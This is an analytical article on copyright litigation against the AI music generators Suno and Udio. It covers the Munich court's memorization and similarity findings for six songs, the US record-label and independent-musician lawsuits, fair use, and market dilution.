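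"Mambo No. 5" raised a separate problem, because Lou Bega's version loops a riff from a 1949 recording by Pérez Prado. The judges decided that the riff was generic and that the newly written vocal part made the refrain an independent work. GEMA could therefore sue without authorization from Prado's heirs.

### From a similar output to a memorized song

The judges next considered whether Suno's model contained the songs. They counted a work as memorized if the parameters held at least part of its content, even inexactly, and not just patterns drawn from it.

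Nobody disputed that the songs were in the training data. The judges therefore thought that comparing the songs with the outputs could prove memorization, provided that the prompts did not specify the music and the outputs were complex enough.

The court found that lyrics leave a composer free to write different music. Words affect how a composer distributes note lengths and accents, since a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat. But they don't determine the pitches, leaps, chords or tempo, and the same text can work as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The judges then ruled out chance, which Suno had not argued, because the outputs were long and matched the songs so extensively.

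Suno's argument about the lyrics mixes the possibility that the words might restrict what any composer would write with the possibility that the model might have learned to connect those words with one particular song. Only the first helps Suno, because the second is memorization. Suno came close to conceding the second in a brief, where it explained that when training data includes several versions of a work, a prompt with rare metadata, such as lyrics, leads to music resembling that work. The judges cited this passage when discussing what causes memorization.

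The judges also cited research by Roh and colleagues (2025), who got close copies from Suno by entering nonsense words that sounded like the original lyrics. The meaning of the words can't explain those copies, but their rhythm might. Outputs from a model that had never trained on the songs would show whether the similarity came from training or from the rhythm of the lyrics, but the judges describe no such test.

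GEMA's repeated prompts did not trouble the judges. Since identical prompts always give identical probabilities, repeating one cannot steer the model toward a song. (The machine translation of the judgment by Munich Regional Court I garbles the passage on chance. It has the next token being "either random or random", where the German has "random or not".)

This answers the accusation of steering but not the problem of selection, since 176 prompts still give 352 chances at a close match. Selection would be a serious flaw if the match were a phrase of five or six notes, but it matters much less when the match continues through the verse, pre-refrain and refrain, which a few hundred attempts are very unlikely to produce by coincidence.

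Suno was also well placed to expose a misleading selection of outputs. It kept finished outputs on its own servers and had analyzed GEMA's prompts, so it could presumably have played the court dozens of outputs that sounded nothing like "Atemlos". The judges mention no such attempt in their account of the evidence. They also noted that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation of how the outputs came about.

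### What "recognizable" means

Under German law, an output can differ from a song and still infringe. It is lawful only if it keeps a sufficient distance from the original, meaning that nobody can recognize the original's protected elements in it. The judges took the details of the test from a December 2025 ruling on furniture by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which requires courts to ask whether the later work contains recognizable creative elements of the earlier one. One small part is enough if it is original in itself, regardless of the overall impression.

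If a generator returned the verse melody of "Forever Young" as a bossa nova with a female singer, the output would infringe if a listener could still recognize the melody, even though the overall impression would be very different. A new melody with Alphaville's synthesizers and falsetto would not infringe, however much it sounded like the band. In principle, the test therefore suits AI music better than the American intrinsic test, which depends on overall feel.

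The judges counted the cool, artificial synthesizer sound of the "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan" outputs in GEMA's favor. Those remarks should carry no weight, because nobody owns that sound and GEMA had asked for it by entering "80s, Synth pop".

The lyrics are a bigger concern. The judges listened to all the originals and outputs in the courtroom on March 9, and the outputs set the original words to music. Anyone who knows "Forever Young" will recognize it from a line of the lyrics, whatever the tune. GEMA made no claim to the words, and the judges do not explain how they disregarded them. Suno's lawyers wanted the court to compare plain piano versions instead, according to a firsthand account of the hearing cited in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions* (McBrearty, 2026). Piano versions would have removed both the words and the synthesizers. Lund's experiment on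 arrangements suggests that the request deserved more attention.

Sheet-music transcriptions partly make up for this, because the judges relied on them as well as on listening. They mainly used the transcriptions in one of GEMA's expert reports, and Suno's differed from these only at isolated points.

### "Forever Young"

The verse melody of "Forever Young" is built on falling thirds. In C major, it moves from G to E, F to D, and E to C, so each pair of notes starts one step lower than the last. It then drops another third and ends on A, although the chord underneath leads a listener to expect G. The judges called this unresolved ending a melodic question mark.

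| Feature | Original | Suno's output |
|---|---|---|
| Verse melody | Falling thirds across bars 2 to 7 | The same, except for one neighboring note in bar 4 |
| End of the verse melody | A | A |
| Start of the refrain | High A, then a descent through G, E and C | The same outline |
| Refrain melody, bar 31 | Falls to A | Stays on C |
| Chords, bars 8 and 16 | A minor, then G major | G major from the start of the bar |
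| Chord, bar 6 | D minor | Blurred, but closer to D major |
| Tempo | Half-time beat | Doubled beat |
| Trumpet | Closing solo | About 20 seconds after the first refrain, and no closing solo |

The judges thought listeners would barely notice the differences in melody and harmony. In bar 31, for example, the A and the C both belong to the underlying F major chord. The judges considered the changed chords to be simplifications that the nearly identical melody masks.

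Suno argued that "Forever Young" itself drew on Pachelbel's Canon and Cat Stevens's "Wild World" (1970). The judges accepted that the verses of "Wild World" and "Forever Young" both descend, but they found no legally relevant similarity to either piece. They gave each comparison one sentence and did not discuss any specific notes.

That explanation is too brief, because parts of the song are common property. Its chords are C, G, A minor, F and G, and the first four are the stock progression from the comedy video that the "Blurred Lines" judge excluded. Falling thirds are also a familiar device. An output that shared only the chords and the general idea of a descending sequence should have been lawful. But Suno's output follows the particular melody through the verse and into the refrain, with one different note in the verse. To defeat a claim based on that melody, Suno would have needed an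 older song with much of the same tune, and the judges mention none.

### "Rasputin"

The prior art was much closer to "Rasputin". The verse resembles the Turkish folk song "Kâtibim", also known as "Üsküdar'a Gider İken". In the first part of the verse, the judges found similar passages but also differences in rhythm and phrasing. The folk song lacks, for instance, the dotted rhythm at the start of the first bar and a quick ornamental figure in the third and seventh. The judges found a clear resemblance in the second part of the verse and in one of the intro's instrumental riffs.

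The folk song "Kâtibim" has no refrain, so the judges found "Rasputin" original because it combines the two verse parts with a newly written refrain. Anyone may use the folk song, but a songwriter who combines it with new material can own the result.

The output also joins a folk-like verse to a contrasting refrain, but it differs most from Boney M.'s song in the places where that song departs from the folk song. The original refrain moves from B minor to B major, which changes the scale, and its melody descends through B, A, G♯, F♯, E and D♯. The output instead moves to D major, a more conventional choice that uses the same seven notes as B minor. Its refrain melody also descends but only partly matches the original. The output also lacks much of the original accompaniment, including the balalaika and string riffs.

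The judges gave three reasons why the refrain was still recognizable. Its rhythm is identical to the original's. The move to D major has a similar effect to the original key change, because the verse contains no D major chord. The output's melody also works as a lower harmony part to the original tune, so a listener can sense the original above it.

The rhythm is weaker evidence than it looks, because GEMA had supplied the words and the judges accepted that words influence note lengths and accents. Still, the words alone would not require an identical rhythm in all three sections, so the output probably did draw on "Rasputin". The harmony-part argument is harder to accept as proof that the output took protected expression, because a lower harmony may remind people of a well-known tune but consists of different notes.

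The finding on "Rasputin" therefore depends heavily on the combination of sections, which the judges described in general terms. An American court would probably have set the folk material aside first, then asked whether enough remained. It might still have ruled for GEMA, but the case would have been closer than "Forever Young".

### The other four songs

The similarity is about as clear for "Big in Japan" as for "Forever Young". The judges found a counterpart in the output for every note of the verse melody. They also found the refrain's core motif, three quick descending notes (F, E, D), in the same prominent places, and the same quarter-note triplet at the end.

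The refrain melody of the "Atemlos" output is nearly identical to the original's. The output also has the same tempo and key, B major, although GEMA had specified neither. Copyright does not protect a key, but the match is useful evidence of copying in fact because a song can be in any of 12 major keys.

In the "Mambo No. 5" output, some notes of the refrain are a half step too low. The judges thought this sounded at most like a singer slightly off pitch.

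"Daddy Cool" is a weaker case. Several vocal notes differ, the strings correspond only loosely, and the third chord of the sequence changes from C minor to B♭ major and later to C major. The judges relied on the identical rhythm of the answering phrases, the simplified bass riff and the alternation between verse and refrain. They wrote that there was no doubt about the other five songs, but treated this one separately.

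### Why the judges refused to appoint experts

Suno asked the court to appoint its own experts on originality, memorization, recognizability and American law. The judges refused all four requests.

Under German law, courts judge the originality of music from the viewpoint of people who are reasonably familiar with music and open to it, and recognizability from the viewpoint of an average listener. The Munich judges counted themselves in both groups. They had also read six private reports on the songs, five from GEMA and one from Suno. In German procedure, such reports are part of a party's case, and judges can weigh them without hiring a neutral expert.

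German law requires a court-appointed expert on originality in exceptional cases. The judges gave the example of an extremely short passage of music, citing *Goldrapper*, a 2015 decision of the Federal Court of Justice about music sampled by the rapper Bushido. A layperson cannot easily tell whether a passage of only a few seconds is a creative choice or a stock musical figure. The judges thought whole songs presented no such difficulty.

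On memorization, the judges reasoned that whether a model's parameters can be a copy is a legal question, and that Suno had not sufficiently addressed the studies GEMA submitted. They researched American law themselves, partly in the library of a Max Planck Institute in Munich.

The Munich judges decided without an expert, whereas the Ninth Circuit insists on expert testimony. For recognizability, the judges have a good argument, since the question is what ordinary people hear. An expert would have been more useful on prior art, where the court's treatment of Pachelbel and Cat Stevens is too brief for a reader to check its conclusion. Memorization is also a poor subject for judges to decide on their own, because being average listeners doesn't help them understand a neural network.

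### McBrearty's doubts

Brian McBrearty, the forensic musicologist who criticized the dembow lawsuit, published his response to the Munich ruling on August 1, before the judgment was public. He had studied some of the sheet music GEMA had posted and found the songs and outputs "very much the same". He questioned how GEMA had obtained the outputs and what they prove about the model.

The full judgment resolves some of McBrearty's questions. He had worried about what GEMA had entered in the style field, since a person can describe a melody's behavior closely without naming a note, but GEMA entered only genres, decades and "male voices". He also wondered whether GEMA had built each attempt on an earlier output and refined its prompts. The judges found that it had used identical prompts in independent runs. McBrearty knew of no musicologist in the case except a GEMA employee, but both sides had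 filed expert reports.

McBrearty's objection to selection still holds. The judges saw one output per song and no sample of the other outputs. He also noticed that GEMA's website shows nine pairs of songs and outputs, including three Modern Talking songs that were not in the lawsuit, and he asked why GEMA had left them out. Nobody outside GEMA knows how many songs it tried without success. The six outputs are still just as similar to the originals, but the case provides no estimate of how many songs Suno's model has memorized.

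He also asked why a model that had memorized "Atemlos" would need 176 attempts. Suno's software picks among possible continuations at random, so a model can memorize a song and still rarely reproduce it. If the model had a 1 percent chance of following the memorized version each time, there would be about a 97 percent chance that at least one of 352 recordings included it. GEMA may also have found a good match early and kept looking for a better one. The number of attempts for "Atemlos" doesn't help Suno on "Mambo No. 5". McBrearty wrote that "four pulls is no sample at all" and that a match after so few should worry the company.

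He argued on musical grounds that the outputs might come from common vocabulary. He wrote that many of the individual gestures are trite, and that the songs are so widely covered that a session player who has never heard the originals could play the riffs. But he conceded that a long series of trite gestures in the same order "stops being trite as a series". The point about covers also matters little to GEMA's claim, because someone who learns "Daddy Cool" from a cover band has still learned the composition, and GEMA was not suing over Boney M.'s recording.

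McBrearty took the chords that differ from the originals as evidence against memorization. In the refrain of "Daddy Cool", Suno replaced C minor with C7, a more common chord before F minor, which suggested to him that the model was generating a likely chord rather than reproducing the original. He admitted that he was guessing at the mechanism. The judges noted the same substitution but considered it a small difference. His example from "Forever Young" weakens his argument, because the output leans toward D major where D minor is the expected chord in C major. A model could also memorize a melody and generate the harmony from general patterns, which would still be memorization under the judges' definition.

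### What else the court decided

The judges found the songs in the model and therefore ruled that the model was a copy. European law covers reproduction "in any form", and the judges compared the model's parameters to an MP3, which discards detail, and to certain JPEG files, which scatter a picture's information. Suno objected that no device can play parameters, but the judges answered that Suno's own generator does.

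Suno also relied on a case in which the EU's highest court refused to protect the taste of a cheese because nobody can identify a taste objectively, but the Munich judges remarked that this lawsuit was about music, not cheese spread.

Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect Suno either. The judges accepted that the exception covers copies made to prepare a training set, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the finished model. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not permit training on protected works at all. The exception also requires lawful access, and Suno had circumvented YouTube's download protection.

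GEMA lost its claim that Suno had made the songs available to the public, a right that requires people to have access when they choose. The judges held that a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts does not have that kind of access. GEMA could have countered this with its other outputs, but it had not submitted them. It won instead on a broader right of communication to the public. The judges reasoned that Suno, with 2.2 million visitors in a single month, was reaching a public even if only one prompt in 176 produced a song close to the original.

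Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the judges applied American law to the training copies. They rejected fair use because the outputs were substantially similar to the songs. Citing the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, they wrote that a court must examine the specific use and weigh how much its purpose differs from the original's against its commercial nature. In McBrearty's account of the reported reasoning, memorization undermined the argument that training is transformative and meant that outputs could replace the originals in the market. The ruling does not bind American courts. McBrearty noted that Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, quickly questioned whether a German court should be deciding American fair use.

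The same Munich court had already found memorization in a text model in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided in November 2025. It held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos", because ChatGPT returned them largely word for word in response to simple requests. Memorization is easier to infer from text than from music because a verbatim passage can be compared without transcribing it, changing its key, or deciding whether a different chord matters.

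A week before the OpenAI ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The two courts disagree less than it seems. Getty had dropped its claim over the outputs during the trial, and the judge worked from evidence that the model stored no images. The Munich judges began with outputs they considered recognizable copies and concluded that the songs must be in the model. An English judge who accepted that conclusion as fact might rule differently from *Getty*.

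When McBrearty wrote, Suno was considering an appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. GEMA can enforce the injunctions in the meantime if it provides security of €150,000 for each. If the appeals judges reject the inference of memorization, they will also have to reject the finding that the model is a copy and reconsider much of the reasoning on fair use.

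## The American lawsuits against Suno and Udio

The American judges had not yet ruled on fair use when the Munich judges rejected Suno's fair use defense. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York in June 2024. They accuse both companies of copying recordings to train their generators, and they cite outputs only as proof of that copying. The biggest American cases could therefore end without a ruling on whether an AI song is too similar to a human one.

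### "Johnny B. Goode" as evidence

Before the lawsuits, Suno refused to identify its training data, calling it confidential business information. The labels tried to infer what the data contained from Suno's outputs. Their testers wrote prompts that described a hit's decade, genre and singer, and added the original lyrics. UMG Recordings' proposed *Second Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats most of the 2024 examples.

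The labels' main example is Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". One prompt asked for 1950s rock and roll, twelve-bar blues and an energetic male singer. An output had the distinctive rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on "go Johnny, go, go". In another, the melody of the first two lines was nearly identical to Berry's, with two slight changes in rhythm and a switch between major and minor. The labels list 29 outputs that resemble the song, but that count means little without knowing how many attempts they made.

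The complaint shows transcriptions of the outputs and the originals in the same key. Red notes match in both pitch and rhythm, and orange notes match in only one. This is a reasonable way to show similarity, but two choices make the songs look closer than they are. The labels count notes as the same pitch if they differ only in mode, so in C, an E and an E flat match. The testers also supplied the lyrics, so some of the matching rhythms may come from the words.

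The other examples vary in strength. An output resembling "Rock Around the Clock" opens with four lines that share many pitches and rhythms with Bill Haley's recording, a similarity that would be hard to explain by chance. For "Great Balls of Fire", the labels emphasize a large leap up to the word "great". Ten outputs have a similar leap, but it is a single interval, and an exclamation is a natural place for a leap.

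The best evidence that Suno trained on particular recordings is a producer tag rather than a melody. A producer tag is a short spoken or sung signature that some hip-hop producers put in their tracks. One output began with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt did not mention him. As with the fake telephone listings in *Feist*, there is no reason for a tag to appear in someone else's work unless it was copied. Because a producer uses the same tag in many tracks, a model can easily memorize it, but the tag doesn't show which track the model learned it from.

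Suno (2024) replied that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode", so an output with Berry's melody does not show that Universal's recording was in the training data. That is correct, since a model could learn the tune from a cover version. But the point no longer mattered once Suno said, in the same filing, that the tens of millions of recordings it had used "presumably included" some belonging to the labels.

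The labels later got access to the training files in secured rooms at the office of Suno's lawyers. They computed an audio fingerprint of each file and had Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, compare the fingerprints with its database. The labels say millions of files matched recordings that they or their affiliates own or control. Fingerprints identify a recording directly, so the labels no longer need the transcriptions to prove what Suno trained on.

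### Why a court may never compare the songs

The 2024 complaint expressly did not claim that the outputs infringed the labels' recordings. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that the amended complaint of August 25, 2026 takes the same position unless discovery shows that outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of the recordings. That phrase follows the wording of section 114(b), which permits imitation of a recording's sounds. Suno (2026) noted in its answer that the labels do not appear to allege infringing outputs.

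The disclaimer was probably unavoidable, because the sheet music shows similarities between compositions, and Suno says the composition of "Johnny B. Goode" belongs to two publishers that are not part of the lawsuit. To win a claim that the outputs infringe, the labels would need evidence about sounds.

Suno's 2024 filing called the disclaimer a concession that "will ultimately prove fatal", arguing that temporary copies are lawful if the finished product does not infringe. But the labels conceded only that they were not claiming the outputs infringed their recordings, and an output that does not copy a recording can still infringe the composition. Suno came close to saying so itself when it accused the labels' lawyers of apparently infringing the publishers' rights by entering the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode".

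Suno's defense could therefore make its outputs relevant again. To decide whether the product is "ultimately non-infringing", a judge might have to consider how often it returns recognizable songs and whether its safeguards work. Suno says that its safeguards are highly effective and that the labels' prompts were unrepresentative and against its rules. Unlike an infringement trial, this inquiry would cover the product as a whole and would not require anyone to decide whether a particular output took too much from a particular song.

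### Settlements, second suits and the schedule

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month. Universal plans a "licensed and protected" service with Udio (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*). Sony is the only major label without a Udio deal (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). Universal and Sony are still suing Suno together.

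The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over money from the settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

| Case | Works | Conduct the plaintiffs challenge | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony v. Suno, first suit (Massachusetts, June 2024) | 560 recordings | Training copies, and bypassing YouTube's download protection | Expert reports due January 28, 2027; motions for a ruling without trial due June 22, 2027 |
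| Universal and Sony v. Suno, second suit (Massachusetts, September 2026) | 60,202 recordings | The same | Suno has asked the judge to pause it |
| Sony v. Udio, first suit (New York, June 2024) | 333 recordings | The same | Both sides expected to seek a ruling on fair use |
| Sony v. Udio, second suit (New York, July 2026) | Thousands of recordings | Training copies | Pending |
| Justice v. Suno (Massachusetts, June 2025) | A proposed class of independent musicians' works | Training copies, bypassing YouTube's protection, and infringing outputs | All three claims are going forward |

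The labels filed second suits because both judges refused to enlarge the first ones. In New York, Sony wanted to add more than 30,000 works. Judge Alvin Hellerstein wrote that this would "expand this action dramatically" (quoted in Todd, *Litigator of the Week Runners-Up and Shout-Outs*, 2026). Sony then filed separately, as Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports. In Massachusetts, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on August 18 to add 61,026 recordings. He suggested a parallel suit, and the labels filed one a month later (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026).

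The number of recordings matters because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringes. The maximum is $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202, well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. A court would be unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but a third of the larger sum would still be about $3 billion.

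Suno answered the second complaint on October 20. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube with the tool YT-DLP, denied that this was unlawful, and again pleaded fair use. It also accused the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music.

Ten days later Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he has ruled on fair use in the first. It argued that the two cases involve the same conduct and defenses, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Saylor had written in August that a parallel case could wait, so Suno's chances look good. No decision on the motion had been reported by early December.

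Press forecasts of a fair use ruling in summer 2026, such as the one in Tech Times, are out of date. By March 2026 the deadline for summary judgment motions had moved to January 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back to Jan. 8*, 2026), and Saylor has since moved it to June 2027. A decision is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### YouTube downloads and the v6 models

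Two disputes in these cases could matter even if Suno wins on fair use for its older models. One is about the "rolling cipher" that protects YouTube's audio files. American law forbids bypassing a measure that controls access to a work, but the ban does not cover measures that only prevent copying. Suno argues that the cipher controls only copying, because anyone can watch a YouTube video. The labels say it controls access to the file.

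Saylor let the labels add this claim in August because deciding it requires facts about how the cipher and the downloading tools work. Hellerstein likewise wanted more facts about Udio. The labels argue that fair use is no defense to bypassing an access control. The claim is worth much less money, with a maximum of $2,500 per act, so one act for each of the 60,202 recordings would come to about $150 million. It also doesn't depend on similarity, because the violation would be complete before Suno had trained anything.

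The second dispute concerns v6, the generation of models that Suno released in September 2026. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) quotes Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, as saying the company trained them "from the ground up on licensed data". But he also listed user data and the "accumulation of all the learnings" behind the models as sources. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels argue in their second suit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

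User data is one possible route. If it includes songs that people made with older versions, v6 could learn from those songs what the older versions had learned from the labels' recordings. Suppose v4 had memorized the melody of "Forever Young" and users had generated a thousand tracks containing it. A model trained on those tracks could memorize the melody without processing Alphaville's record.

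That would be a serious problem for Suno in a songwriter's lawsuit, but less of one in a label's. If the older model's tracks only imitate a recording, copying them does not copy the recording. The labels would have to show that the tracks contain actual sounds from their recordings, or persuade the court that v6 is unlawful because Suno used unlawful models to help build it.

Suno announced in August 2026 that it would retire all its earlier models when the new ones launched (Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*). Retiring them may reduce copying, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the labels' prompts on the versions that produced the evidence. Suno has told the court that it is preserving relevant data.

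### Whether training is fair use

Suno's main precedents concern intermediate copying, in which a company copies a work as a step toward making something else. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game developer Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, then sold games that competed with Sega's. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use. Suno argues that it did much the same with music. It says that nobody heard its copies, that it used them to learn how genres work, and that nobody owns a genre.

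The argument is strong if Suno's models learned only style. In *Sega*, the developer needed the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect, and wrote its own games. But training can also lead a model to memorize a particular chorus, and if the model reproduces that chorus, Suno has taken more than an unprotected style.

The labels stress that Suno copied entire recordings, that music is creative work at the core of copyright, and that Suno uses it commercially to make more music for the same listeners. Like the Munich judges, they rely on the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision. Under that decision, a commercial use with the same purpose as the original usually needs some further justification.

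Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on similar arguments about books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", but he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026) puts this at roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, and reports that the authors kept any claims over outputs. Weeks after that settlement, the record labels asked to add the YouTube claim against Suno.

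Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Earlier in the same case, he had rejected the theory that every output is an infringing derivative work. Like Alsup, he considered the training transformative, but he wrote that the thirteen authors who sued had made the wrong arguments and that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances.

Neither ruling binds Saylor or Hellerstein, and in both cases there was little evidence that the models' outputs copied the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Anthropic's Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup said that the case would have been different if they had. In *Kadrey*, even prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than about 50 words of any of them. The labels could distinguish their case by pointing to outputs that follow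 a hit's melody for several lines. The "Johnny B. Goode" transcriptions may now be most valuable for this purpose, although Suno will argue that the labels cannot sue over the melody.

The licensing deals may also affect whether the training counts as fair use. Labels say that unlicensed training deprives them of fees. Both judges in the book cases rejected a similar argument as circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law requires one. The U.S. Copyright Office took a different view in a May 2025 report on generative AI training, which said that unlicensed copying looks less fair where companies can readily buy licenses. When those judges ruled, no major label had licensed either generator. Since then, Universal and Warner have both signed deals, and in August 2026 the music company BMG licensed its recordings and compositions to Suno without having sued. Suno can respond that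 companies facing a possible multibillion-dollar judgment will pay for licenses even if they don't need them.

### Market dilution

The fourth fair use factor is the effect of the defendant's use on the market for the original. Courts have usually looked for substitution, as when someone streams an unauthorized copy instead of the record. Under the broader theory of market dilution, if a model trained on songs produces a huge quantity of competing music, that competition counts as harm even if no new song resembles any old one.

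The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in its report while acknowledging that it was "uncharted territory". The statute refers to any effect on the market, the office reasoned, and a flood of AI works can reduce sales of the works the model trained on. The report also mentioned the dilution of royalty pools, which is the clearest way to see the effect in music. A streaming service typically sets aside a pot of money and divides it by share of streams. A recording with s of the service's T streams gets

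payment = R × s / T,

where R is the pot. If AI tracks account for a fraction f of all streams, then human recordings share (1 − f) × R. At 2 percent of streams, they lose 2 percent of their royalties. With a fixed pot, that is the loss whether the AI streams replace human ones or add to them.

The labels' second complaint cites a report from the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of daily new uploads in July 2026. This shows how fast people are making AI tracks, but a track earns nothing unless somebody plays it. If that half of uploads attracted 1 percent of streams, human musicians would lose 1 percent. The labels will need evidence about listening and licensing revenue.

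The labels may also need to show how much of the loss comes from training on their recordings. Suppose AI tracks take 5 percent of streams, but a generator trained only on licensed music would have taken 3 percent. Then the unlicensed training accounts for two percentage points. If Suno's v6 is as popular as its predecessors and really did train without the labels' recordings, Suno can argue that the competition would have come anyway. If the labels prove that v6 learned from the older models, that argument fails.

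Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit, because one person with a generative model can produce countless competing works. He expected copyright owners to win many cases on dilution, but the authors in his case had presented no meaningful evidence of it.

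He is right that scale affects the size of the harm, but it is less clear whether copyright should count this kind of harm. Copyright does not protect musicians from lawful competitors, and if a scathing parody ruins the market for a song, that harm does not count against the parodist. But fair use is an exception for someone who has already copied protected works, so it is reasonable to ask what that copying made possible. A human band that studies a thousand records may not have copied any of them in the legal sense, whereas Suno has admitted downloading audio for training and has to justify that.

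Suno replies that the labels simply dislike competition. In its 2024 filing, it noted that musicians campaigned against records in the 1930s, synthesizers in the 1960s and drum machines in the 1980s. It also cited *Sega* and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*, both of which found fair use even though the new product competed with the old. Musicians have feared new technology before, but drum machines could be made without copying millions of records. The cases are a better answer because they establish that competition does not rule out fair use, though neither involved a product that can generate unlimited competitors to the works it copied.

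If courts accept the dilution theory, a developer could be liable for training even if every song its product makes is lawfully derivative. A musicologist's finding that a song copied only style would protect the user who released it, but it would not rebut the claim against the developer. The finding might even help the labels, since a song in the same style competes for the same listeners.

### Independent musicians who do sue over outputs

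Tony Justice, a country singer, brought the lawsuits most likely to require courts to compare songs. He sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York in June 2025, on behalf of independent artists, songwriters and producers whose work has appeared on streaming services since 2021.

Suno (2025) asked the court to dismiss the claim over outputs, arguing that a new recording can infringe an older one only by using its actual sounds. *First Amended Complaint* (Justice, 2025), filed in response the next month, added a music publisher as a plaintiff. The plaintiffs now assert rights in compositions as well as recordings, and Suno's argument does not cover compositions.

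The amended complaint has about 100 examples of outputs that replicate or resemble existing songs, but none of those songs belongs to Justice or his co-plaintiffs. Suno argued that the plaintiffs had to identify an output that infringed their own work. Saylor (2026) disagreed on August 20 in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, finding "no categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at this stage. He reasoned that if Suno's model had copied other people's songs, it had plausibly copied the plaintiffs' songs too. He left the proof until after the plaintiffs have had access to Suno's records.

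Suno had also pointed out that its product is public, so the plaintiffs could look for infringing outputs themselves. Saylor answered that what they can generate now is a separate issue from what the model has ever generated. He is right, and the old outputs may be better evidence. A song that an ordinary user got from an ordinary prompt would avoid the objection that lawyers had provoked the result. But the plaintiffs would need similarity software to search an enormous archive for their own melodies.

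Saylor relied on *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case about images in which a California judge let artists proceed without identifying an infringing output. He distinguished three earlier rulings, including Chhabria's 2023 order in *Kadrey*, because the plaintiffs in those cases had claimed that every output infringed and that they need not show any similarity. Justice accepts that he must show similarity, and Saylor quoted the usual ordinary-observer standard for it.

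In *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It*, McBrearty (2026) objects to drawing conclusions about obscure songs from famous ones. "Johnny B. Goode" exists online in covers, live versions, karaoke tracks and guitar lessons, so a model may train on the same tune many times, while an independent country song may appear only once. A model could easily memorize the famous song and not the obscure one, so examples of memorized hits are weak evidence that a model memorized Justice's songs.

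Research on memorization mostly supports McBrearty, since repetition seems to make copying more likely but doesn't guarantee it. His objection is also stronger against Justice personally than against the class. If a model could reproduce one in every 10,000 little-known songs, there would be about a 0.5 percent chance that it could reproduce any of the songs of a plaintiff who had 50. In a class with a million songs, it could reproduce about 100. Saylor's inference would then be very plausible for somebody in the class, though quite implausible for any particular member.

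The output claim will be a problem when the plaintiffs ask Saylor to certify the class, which generally requires that common questions outweigh individual ones. Whether Suno downloaded recordings from YouTube is a common question, but each allegation that an output copied a particular chorus needs its own comparison of the two songs and its own search for earlier music. The training claims suit a class action far better, and the plaintiffs might end up with a class for those claims and individual lawsuits over outputs.

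Other cases are at earlier stages. In October 2025, the songwriter David Woulard and a group of independent artists filed suits against both companies in Illinois, with claims under copyright law and the state's biometric and publicity laws. Round Hill Music, which owns song catalogs, sued Suno in California on August 17, 2026 and says its damages could exceed $1 billion. The Chicks and 15 other artists have joined the Isbell suit over names and voices, according to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026).

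## What evidence could separate copying from coincidence

A court that compares an AI song with an older one still has to decide whether any resemblance comes from copying or coincidence. When the defendant is a human songwriter, proof that they had heard the older song helps. Suppose only one songwriter in 50 has heard an obscure ballad. Proof that the defendant heard it multiplies the odds of copying by 50, because most people who might have written something similar by coincidence never heard it. For an AI generator, proof that the ballad was in the training data barely changes the odds, because the developer would have trained the generator on the ballad whether or not this output copied it.

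Training records are more useful for clearing a developer than for proving copying. A model can't have copied a song if no version of it was in the training data, no earlier model passed it on and the user didn't supply it. If the song was in the training data, copying still has to be inferred almost entirely from the resemblance. Plaintiffs in the western states can no longer rely on the inverse ratio rule, which let them show less similarity when they had strong proof of access.

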